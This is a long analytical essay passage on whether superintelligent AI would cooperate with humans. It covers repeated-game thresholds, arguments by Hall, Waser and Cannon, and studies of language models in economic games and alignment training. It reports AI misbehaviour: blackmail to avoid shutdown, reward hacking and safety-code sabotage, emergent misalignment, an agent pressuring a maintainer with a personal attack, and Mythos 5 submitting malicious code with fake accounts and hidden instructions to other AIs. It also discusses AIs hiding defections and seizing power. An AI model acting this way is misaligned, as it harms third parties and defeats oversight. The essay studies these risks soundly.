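Defecting is better whatever the other player does, because it earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two selfish players therefore end up with 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had cooperated. More intelligence would not help them, because neither has made a mistake.

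Things change if the same two players meet again and again, with no fixed last round. Let δ (delta) be what a point in the next round is worth to a player, compared with a point now. A δ of 0.9 could mean that the player is slightly impatient, or that there is a 10% chance of the game ending before the next round. Suppose both players follow a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 points a round, which are worth

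3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects gets 5 points once and then 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Even a completely selfish player does at least as well by cooperating if they value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

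Milder punishments can also deter cheating, but only if players are more patient. Under tit for tat, a player copies the other's last move. A player who cheats once can restore cooperation by cooperating in the next round while the other player defects. The cheat then gets 5 and then 0 over the two rounds, instead of 3 and then 3. Cheating brings no gain when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ has to be at least two thirds.

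Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate, so mutual defection is also stable, whatever δ is. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor" in complex adaptive systems, a state they tend to settle into, and treats defection as a pathological exception. The repeated prisoner's dilemma does not support a claim that strong, because players can settle into at least two states, and which one they reach depends on how they start and what they expect of each other.

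Cooperation can also break down when everyone knows which round is last. If the game has ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so selfish players defect then. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens, a defection in round nine can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

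### Why the result fails when one side cannot retaliate

The threshold of 0.5 depends on what a player gets after cheating, which was 1 point a round. Call this amount v. The threshold then becomes

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − v)

Suppose one player is a superintelligence and the other is humanity. If people can hold the AI to 2 points a round after it cheats, it will cooperate only if δ is at least 0.67. If they can only hold it to 2.8 points, the threshold rises to 0.91, and at 3 points it reaches 1, so even a very patient AI has no reason to cooperate. If people cannot retaliate at all, the AI can take 5 points in every round instead of 3. A more patient AI then has a stronger incentive to cheat, because it gives more weight to the future rounds in which it could take 5.

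People could retaliate without force by refusing to work with an AI that had cheated them. If the AI needed their work, that alone might push v below 3. But if it could replace them with machines, v would be whatever it could produce without them. An AI that does better alone than with people has no selfish reason to keep cooperating with them.

People also have to notice that the AI has cheated. Suppose they catch each defection with probability q, respond to a caught defection with grim trigger, and otherwise keep cooperating. With the original payoffs, the threshold is 1/(1 + q), which is 0.5 if they catch every defection and 0.91 if they catch one in ten. A superintelligence would probably be very good at hiding its defections.

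### Hall's moral ladder

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues in *Ethics for Machines* (2000) that evolution would push AIs towards morality. He starts with human moral codes. Many dealings within a group resemble the prisoner's dilemma, and before modern science people could not work out the long-term effects of many of their actions. A rule that went against their own interests and common sense could still make the group larger, richer or stronger in war. Successful groups spread and others imitated them, so the rules that benefited groups lasted. Hall concludes that moral codes can guide people better than their own reasoning would.

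He expects something similar to happen to machines. Some societies of AIs would waste so much effort fighting each other that they died out, while those that happened to acquire sound moral behaviour would prosper.

Hall developed the idea around 2007 in a talk also called *Ethics for Machines*. It draws on tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Programs that scored well had more copies in the next generation, and over time cooperative programs took over. Hall noticed that a trusting program that did well late in the process would have been exploited in the early generations, when most of the others cheated. The strategy that did best at each stage was often slightly nicer than the average, and he calls this gradual climb the moral ladder.

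A small calculation shows how the climb can start. Suppose the programs play matches of ten rounds with the payoffs above. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 points each. A tit-for-tat player gets 9 against a program that always defects, and two programs that always defect get 10 each. If nearly everyone is a cheat, then, a cheat averages about 10. A tit-for-tat player that meets its own kind in a fraction f of its matches averages

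30f + 9(1 − f)

This is more than 10 when f exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%. Cooperators can be very rare and still do better than the cheats, as long as they meet each other often enough.

Hall thinks AIs would be especially good at this. They could read about Axelrod's tournaments instead of learning from their own mistakes, and they could publish the part of their code that sets out their goals, so that other AIs could check that they were trustworthy. They would also plan further ahead. Early chess programs sometimes took a pawn with their queen because they did not look far enough ahead to see that they would lose the queen on the next move. Hall regards much cheating as the same kind of blunder, and he thinks the presence of other intelligent minds makes the cheat more likely to suffer for it later. In the formula above, their presence raises q. He predicted that in 50 years AIs would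 be "essentially the only really moral creatures".

This is a good argument that AIs would learn to cooperate with each other, but a much weaker one that they would cooperate with humans. All the programs in Axelrod's tournaments had the same two moves and the same payoffs, and none of them could take over the computer and delete the rest. Humans also can't publish their source code, so it isn't clear how they would gain the trust of AIs that cooperate because they have read each other's code.

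Hall's account of human history gives another reason for doubt. He thinks moral codes tend to include more outsiders over time, because larger groups gain from trade and security, but only where competition for resources is not too great. He also points out that societies have functioned under codes that gave some people far fewer rights than others, as in slavery. AIs could likewise be scrupulously honest with each other while treating humans about as well as people treat cattle.

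Evolution also needs many competing AIs and a lot of time. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall offers his picture as an alternative to one in which a single psychopathic AI suddenly becomes superhuman and takes over. But if that happened, the AI would have no competitors, so evolution could not select against it.

Hall wants people to work out how their own moral sense operates and build something like it into machines, rather than leave the matter to evolution. He expects many societies of AIs to rise and fall before moral ones prevail, and writes, "Personally I don't want to wait." He also thinks making superhuman sociopaths would be plainly stupid. If people built a moral sense into machines because they feared such sociopaths, that would be a special safety measure.

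### Waser's villagers

The AI researcher Mark Waser bases his version of the claim on foresight. Omohundro had warned that without goals to the contrary, AIs would probably pursue resources like human sociopaths. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser (2014) repeats his 2008 reply that an AI able to see far enough ahead would realise that ignoring other people's interests works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He offers humans as proof that intelligent beings can learn this.

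Fox and Shulman replied by asking what happens if the AI is too powerful for the villagers to threaten. In the repeated game, this is the case where v is 3 or more.

The reply is right about an AI that people cannot hurt. But the formula only requires that the weaker side can make the stronger side lose more by cheating than it gains, which is a less demanding condition than the roughly equal power required in the LessWrong entry on benevolence. People avoid wasps' nests, for example, even though they are far stronger than wasps. They stop avoiding them once they have insecticide, and a superintelligence might be able to invent something that works the same way against people.

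Waser's second answer, which does not depend on threats, is that many different minds solve problems better than one enormous mind, so being sociable will always beat being sociopathic in the end. Özkural (2014) similarly says in *Godseed* that selfishness "defies rationality" because species that collaborate are superior to any single individual, and he gives science as an example of what collaboration can achieve.

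Özkural's conclusion does not follow, because a group's success does not show that every member has a selfish reason to help it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators do better than two defectors, but each cooperator would do even better by defecting while the other cooperates. Waser's argument also does not establish which minds an AI would need. A superintelligence that valued different points of view could build many AIs that thought differently. It would need people only if they contributed something that those AIs could not provide with fewer resources.

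However, Waser's argument identifies a real gap in the case for equal power, because partners can be useful to each other without being able to threaten each other. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, often arises between species that pose no threat to each other. Bacteria in the human gut help people digest food and get a warm place to live. Their usefulness keeps them safe, but only until someone takes antibiotics for an unrelated infection. Humans would be in a similar position if a superintelligence kept them only for their usefulness.

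The villagers might also be other AIs. An AI that betrayed humans could lose the trust of machines strong enough to punish it. This would protect people only if the other AIs saw the betrayal as a sign that the AI might betray them too, and they might not. Most people who eat meat would not expect another meat-eater to cheat them in business. The other AIs would also have to be willing to punish it on someone else's behalf, even if doing so left them worse off.

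In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a LessWrong post, Waser says that a rational community would punish members who behaved unethically, if only by refusing to help them. He also says that societies tend to settle into lasting ethical cooperation, but not into slavery that the victims can refuse. However, people who could not resist a superintelligence would have to submit, and his argument does not imply that this arrangement would be unstable.

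Waser still thinks sociability eventually prevails, but he accepts that a badly designed AI could be sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem". In his view, moral sense rather than rationality keeps humans in check, because cheating is often rational. He therefore wants AIs to have emotions like guilt and shame that they cannot remove.

His example of what can go wrong otherwise is Eurisko, an early AI program that wrote its own rules for making discoveries. One of these rules quickly earned nearly the highest possible rating because, whenever the program came up with a valuable new conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program's makers eventually had to put some of its code where the program could not change it. Waser's safeguard resembles theirs, and like Hall's, it depends on someone deciding to build it.

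### Cannon's answer to Fox

Cannon agrees with Fox that people should engineer benevolence into a superintelligence, and he says that failing to do this would be far too risky. But he questions several of Fox's arguments that benevolence would not emerge by itself.

Fox had used the way humans treat horses to show the limits of being kind for one's own advantage. Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. It is, but horses won better treatment because some humans came to care about them, not because the horses threatened to stop cooperating. The movement is therefore evidence that a powerful species can become benevolent towards weaker ones, not that selfishness will make it act benevolently. Even as evidence of benevolence, the movement is mixed, because factory farming has grown.

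Cannon also asks whether an AI could win at chess, make money or cure cancer if it destroyed the conditions those activities require. Making money seems to require an economy, though the other participants might be AIs. Chess requires an opponent, but that could be another program. An AI that wanted paperclips or digits of pi would need nothing from people once it could run its own factories and computers. Cannon's argument gives an AI a reason to spare humans only if its goal includes them in some essential way, and someone would have to give it such a goal.

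Finally, Cannon doubts that a non-benevolent superintelligence could last. He thinks that evolutionary pressures have made humans more benevolent and that an AI too inflexible to respond to such pressures would not survive. The pressures on humans came largely from other people, who could help, shun or fight someone depending on how that person behaved. A superintelligence with no serious rivals would not face those pressures. Even if Cannon is right about the long run, a superintelligence could do irreversible harm to humanity well before it disappeared.

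### Whether reasoning makes models more cooperative

If more intelligent agents are better able to see that cooperation benefits them, then more capable AI models should cooperate more, at least where it does benefit them. Researchers have started to test this by having language models play economic games.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of AI agents, describes language models as "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma and reports one comparison in which three models cooperated at least as much as a typical human. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), however, five small open models all cooperated at rates that differed from the human rate, whether their partners stayed the same or changed. The overview also mentions a finding that GPT-4 was unusually unforgiving and defected permanently after its partner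 defected once, much as grim trigger requires.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether reasoning reduces cooperation, mainly using a public goods game, which is like a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each of four players either keeps some points or puts them into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and share it equally, so each point a player contributes gives the group 2 points but returns only half a point to the contributor.

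OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it work through a series of steps first, the rate fell sharply, reaching 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by almost 58%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so some of the fall may come from how the model framed the problem, not from thinking longer.

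Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They ran each model 100 times on each game. In the dictator game, shown in the last column below, one player divides some points and the other has to accept the split.

| Model | Contributed to the common pot | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average share given away in the dictator game |
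|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 93 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 32% |

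The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair and every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. Google's model went from always contributing to almost never contributing, while Claude hardly changed. So reasoning does not eliminate cooperation by itself, and its effect seems to depend on the underlying model. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

The dictator game is the closest of these to the situation that worries Fox and Shulman, because the other player can do nothing in return. All eight models still gave away more than a quarter of the points on average, and the prospect of retaliation can't explain why. This is somewhat encouraging, since a purely selfish player would give nothing, but o1 did give nothing in 16% of its trials.

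In a one-round game, a good reasoner who wanted points should contribute less. The claim that cooperation pays is about repeated dealings, so Li and Shirado's ten-round version tests it better. Groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points per player, against 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

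The o1 players missed most of what they could have gained, which counts against the idea that a better reasoner will learn to cooperate on its own. But the game is an imperfect test of foresight, because Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would continue.

The results on punishment are less consistent. In one game, a player could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person badly, much as the other AIs would have to do in the version of Waser's argument where they are the villagers. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59. But the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more in this game than the ordinary versions, so the study does not show that reasoning generally makes models less willing to enforce rules for others.

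Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models the power to punish each other in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them out. Players also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the punished player. Each player would get 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

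The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of them ever contributed 5 or fewer. Humans in the experiment that inspired this one averaged 18.3. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and its o1-preview averaged 9.2. These two models contributed 5 or fewer in more than half of all cases.

Another reasoning model, o3-mini, cooperated more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at the medium one and 12.6 at the high one. But its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round at the low setting to 37.0 at the high one, which is less than the 40 everyone would have had if nobody had contributed. Only punishment could have reduced earnings that far, so the players must have spent heavily on punishing each other. The power to punish can support cooperation, but players who use it badly can lose more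 than they gain.

### Whether capability helps when cooperating is free

In these games, a selfish player can gain by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Ten copies of a model spent 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other copies. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept the information. The researchers told every model to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for what it needed and always sending what others requested.

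Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of that and Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 65%. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17%, while o3-mini, a weaker model from the same company, achieved 50%. Across all eight models, performance was not significantly correlated with general capability, as measured by ratings on a public leaderboard (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but the result does not fit the idea that capable agents reliably cooperate when they lose nothing by it.

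The gap between o3 and o3-mini probably does not reflect a difference in willingness to help. A model can fail at this task because it withholds information or because it is bad at requesting information and finishing its work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests and the models only had to answer, o3 scored 15% and o3-mini 17%, so they were about equally unhelpful. When the system answered every request, both scored over 90%, which shows they could do the rest of the work.

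The result for o3-mini is odd because in the ordinary game it had answered about 95% of the requests it received. Perhaps it behaved differently when it received a large number of automatic requests. Given the same requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99% and 91%.

A modest bonus for sharing information substantially improved the performance of models that had been withholding it, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the performance of those that had struggled with the work. People can therefore often get models to cooperate by arranging their incentives and instructions well, though a superintelligence might not let people control those arrangements.

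### Bigger models and different developers

The best evidence that capability does increase cooperation comes from Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. It is also the broadest of the four studies, covering 38 games and 25 models from seven developers. In its prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players are told that the game lasts ten rounds. The study labels the two options with letters such as J and F to keep models from reacting to loaded words.

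Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Humans cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game once. The models were much more alike in games that mainly test skill at coordinating or guessing what others will do, so they had learned similar strategic skills but differed greatly in their tendency to cooperate.

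Larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones from the same family. Anthropic's four larger models scored between 69% and 71.5%, compared with about 40% for two versions of its small Haiku model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48%, far above the small GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Affonso suggests that larger models may have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms they absorb from text.

Part of this difference may come from their opponents. The nine larger models played only against simple programmed strategies, whereas the 16 others also played against each other. Most of the Claude models tend to cooperate with partners that cooperate and defect against those that defect, so they would score higher against more cooperative opponents even with the same strategy. Comparisons among the 16 avoid this problem and show the same pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more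 than the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano (38.5% against 15.1%), and GPT-5 Mini more than GPT-5 Nano (6.3% against 1.5%).

Newer models are not consistently more cooperative than older ones. The cooperation rate of Google's small models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. If growing intelligence were the main cause of these changes, both companies' rates should have moved in the same direction.

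Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. This is probably because companies train their models differently, though the study cannot isolate which part of the training matters. Anthropic's models were among the most cooperative, but the company trains them on written principles of good conduct, partly for safety reasons, so their scores cannot show what would happen without special safety measures.

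In the study, the larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their individual scores are imprecise. The stated total is 51,906 trials, but the counts for the study's two parts add up to about 57,900.

All four studies share other limits. Their players win points that are of no use to them, and the models have probably read about these games, as Li and Shirado acknowledge. The players are nearly always other AIs or simple programs, so the results provide little evidence about how models treat people. None of the studies includes a model released after April 2026. In most of the games the players are equally powerful, but the argument about superintelligence concerns players with unequal power.

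### The last round

One of Affonso's results does bear on that argument. An AI that successfully seizes power has in effect reached the last round of its game with humanity, because nobody can punish it afterwards. How models behave in a round they know is the last is therefore more informative than how often they cooperate overall.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through the ninth, but it never cooperated in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also dropped to zero in the tenth round. One would expect this from a player that builds a good reputation only in order to use it, and so stops cooperating when the incentive ends.

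Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost 100% of the time at the start and still did so about 56% and 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for humans. The last-round figures may understate how often they cooperate with a cooperative partner. Some of Opus 4.6's opponents were programs that always defected, and it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated but less than 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. The Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit when explaining their choices, even at the end. Affonso thinks they may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may simply not have applied backward induction.

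If the first explanation is correct, these models are disposed to cooperate even against their incentives, which is closer to what would protect people from an AI that no longer needed to fear them. But this would not show that cooperation benefits every intelligent agent, because cooperating in the last round does not benefit the models. The Gemini results also show that a model can be just as capable of playing the game without this disposition.

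The two kinds of player can also be hard to tell apart in advance. Someone who watched Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 play a friendly partner might see both cooperate for nine rounds. Affonso could compare them in the tenth because the experiment had a fixed number of rounds, announced at the start. With a real superintelligence, the last round would come when the AI judged itself strong enough to win, and people might not know that it had come.

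## The claim that an AI trained on human culture inherits human decency

In Affonso's games, the most cooperative models often kept cooperating in the last round, when they no longer gained by it. If this was more than a failure to think ahead, the disposition may have come from the human writing that the models learned from. On this view, an AI picks up concern for people from that writing, roughly as a child picks up an accent, without having to work out morality by reasoning or discover that kindness is in its interest.

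### How a language model gets a character

Companies build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, websites and conversations. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The penalty for each prediction is

−log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it only 0.01 gets a penalty of 4.6. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal connections to make such penalties smaller.

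Predicting text well requires knowledge of people. Suppose a story describes a nurse who notices that a colleague has given a patient the wrong dose. To predict the next sentence, a model needs some idea of how conscientious and frightened nurses behave, and which kind this one is. Training rewards the model for continuing either nurse's story convincingly, not for being conscientious itself. A pretrained model can therefore write as a saint, a con artist or a bored teenager, depending on the text it is continuing.

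The second stage, post-training, narrows this range. Developers train the model on examples of how a helpful assistant answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers and actions that score well. Much of this training makes the model more likely to produce one of the characters it has already learned, though it can also change that character.

A simplified calculation shows what this selection can and can't do. Suppose that after pretraining the assistant could turn out to be either a decent character or a malicious one, with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the decent one. Each training example then changes the odds:

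new odds = old odds × P(example | decent) / P(example | malicious)

If both characters would have given the same polite answer, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1. Even a million polite answers would not rule out a malicious character that is polite whenever people are checking. So the hope that decency comes by default depends heavily on the starting odds, which come from human text. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the formula helps explain some odd experimental results.

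### Why good conduct might come by default

The AI researcher John Wentworth gave an early version of the argument in *Alignment by Default* (2020). He thinks many everyday concepts are natural abstractions, meaning summaries of the world that very different minds would find useful. Anyone who wants to predict what happens in a forest, for example, will end up with something like the concept of a tree. If human values are also a natural abstraction, a system that learns to predict people will form a concept of those values without anyone defining them. Developers would then only need to get the system to choose its actions using that concept, by giving it rough feedback about which actions are good.

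Wentworth also saw how this could fail. The people giving feedback make mistakes, so their feedback matches what they would approve of more closely than it matches what is good for people. With enough feedback, the system might learn to aim for approval instead.

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were more confident, putting the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. They argue that human values can't be very complicated, since almost everyone in a society understands them, so models will learn them before acquiring dangerous abilities. They also point out that training shapes an AI more directly than upbringing shapes a child, because parents can only respond to what a child does, while a training algorithm adjusts the connections that produced the behaviour. This second argument is about what developers can achieve if they try, so it is better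 evidence that safety measures would work than that they are unnecessary.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini discuss programs that store an AI's goals, plans and memories as ordinary sentences and use a language model to reason about them. If the stored goal is to organise a Valentine's Day party, the agent can use its grasp of English to work out what a party involves, including that the guests should enjoy it. Nobody has to translate the goal into a numerical reward, a step at which older systems often went wrong. People can also read the plans. These advantages depend on the written sentences actually controlling what the agent does.

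### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that current language models are mostly not ruthless. He still expects a superintelligence to lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits, unless someone makes a technical breakthrough first.

Byrnes asks how an AI could do something impressive, such as founding and running innovative companies for years. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so the AI must have some way of finding actions that work. Byrnes sees only two ways that succeed in practice. An AI can imitate what a skilled human would do, which copies human restraint along with the skill. Or it can pursue certain outcomes by searching for whatever actions bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. This kind of search includes no restraint unless someone adds it. If the goal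 is for people to be happy, the search may select forcibly drugging them, and a penalty for lying only discourages lies that would be caught.

Byrnes then argues that imitation will not lead to superintelligence. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what humans already know, and developers will eventually reach superintelligence with some other kind of AI. If developers do find a way to push language models far beyond human knowledge, it will be by turning the models into consequentialists. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in both cases.

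To support this, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find whole new sciences. Some process in the box must have selected which new ideas to keep. If the models had kept whatever seemed right, errors would have piled up, so the selection must have depended on what worked. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute the influence of the original human text.

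One commenter replied that humans did invent science from nothing by pursuing outcomes, and that most of them are not ruthless because they also have social instincts. A model that imitated people well enough might copy both the inventiveness and the instincts. Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not at imitating the learning in between. This explains why imitation might not produce open-ended learning, but not why a model that started with human-like concern for people would have to lose it when it began to pursue outcomes.

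Byrnes wrote in February 2026 that language models could not yet open up new fields as humans do, and he expected superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI. People have since used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions a proof made with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof is much less than a thousand years of new science, but it makes the other branch of Byrnes's dilemma more pressing, in which developers push language models past human knowledge. The claim of inherited decency then depends on how much of that decency the model keeps.

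### Understanding human values and adopting them

For inherited decency to protect people, an AI must understand human values, adopt them as its own, and keep them through further training and growing power. The first condition is the easiest to accept. Language models give sensible moral advice on a wide range of subjects, as GPT-4o did when Thorstad asked it about giving everyone tumours. But understanding human values doesn't mean adopting them, since con artists also need to understand what people value.

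Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what models prefer in *Utility Engineering*. They showed models pairs of outcomes, each described in a sentence or so, and asked which they preferred. They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would account for the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

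P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the AI chooses x about 84% of the time. No set of utilities fits well if a model answers at random or goes in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Larger and more capable models gave fewer circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and utility functions fitted their answers better. Nobody would have chosen some of these preferences for them. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models' answers also showed more opposition to having their values changed, which would be reassuring only if those values were good.

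These results count against the idea that a model absorbs the moral views most people would defend, but they don't show that it would act on the preferences it reports. Choosing between two sentences is not much like a real task such as running a hospital, and a consistent pattern of answers could have little influence on what a model does there. The models had also been through post-training, so the odd preferences may not have come from human text.

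Human text also contains plenty of spite. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into changing his mind. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a real-world warning sign. Writers have published personal attacks on their critics for centuries, and an AI trained on human culture can learn to do the same.

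### Whether the values survive further training

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) provides the most surprising evidence on this claim. The researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without disclosing the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards, the model sometimes told users that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave harmful advice on everyday problems. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were like this, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

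In a comparison experiment, a model was trained on code with the same security holes, but in the training examples the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not turn malicious.

The formula for the odds explains the difference. Suppose a decent assistant would secretly supply dangerous code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. If the odds on the decent character start at 99 to 1, one such example reduces them to about 2 to 1, and a second raises the malicious character's probability to about 96%. But if the user asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, and the odds would hardly move. Actual training takes thousands of examples, but the odds shift in the same direction.

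In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found signs of such a character inside the model. They identified a pattern of internal activity that strengthened in models that had become misaligned. In ordinary text, the same pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. They also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. The decent character is therefore easy to lose and, at least in these experiments, easy to recover if someone notices the problem and acts.

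Ordinary product development can accidentally have effects similar to training a model on deliberately dangerous code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then rewarded it for passing tests on which those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to do other harmful things, such as sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented these other harmful behaviors, although it still cheated. This again fits the idea that a model's behavior depends on what its training implies about its character.

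Deliberate moral training can also improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on. In earlier research, Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried several remedies on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score on the test, but not its conduct in separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour in the fictional ones to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

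This is good evidence that models can learn reasons for behaving well and apply them in new situations, but it has considerable limits. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the alignment training of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If deliberate training can fail in this way, good habits a model happened to pick up from books are unlikely to be more dependable.

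The effect of growing power is harder to test, because nobody has given a model lasting power over people. Most of the decency in human writing is between people who need each other or could one day hurt each other, and people with unchecked power have often behaved much worse. An AI that reproduced human conduct might also behave worse as it gained power.

### Mythos 5 and the real maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and ran the model without the safeguards that normally stop dangerous hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected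 real people and organisations.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed, but when Anthropic replayed the run from one point onwards, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

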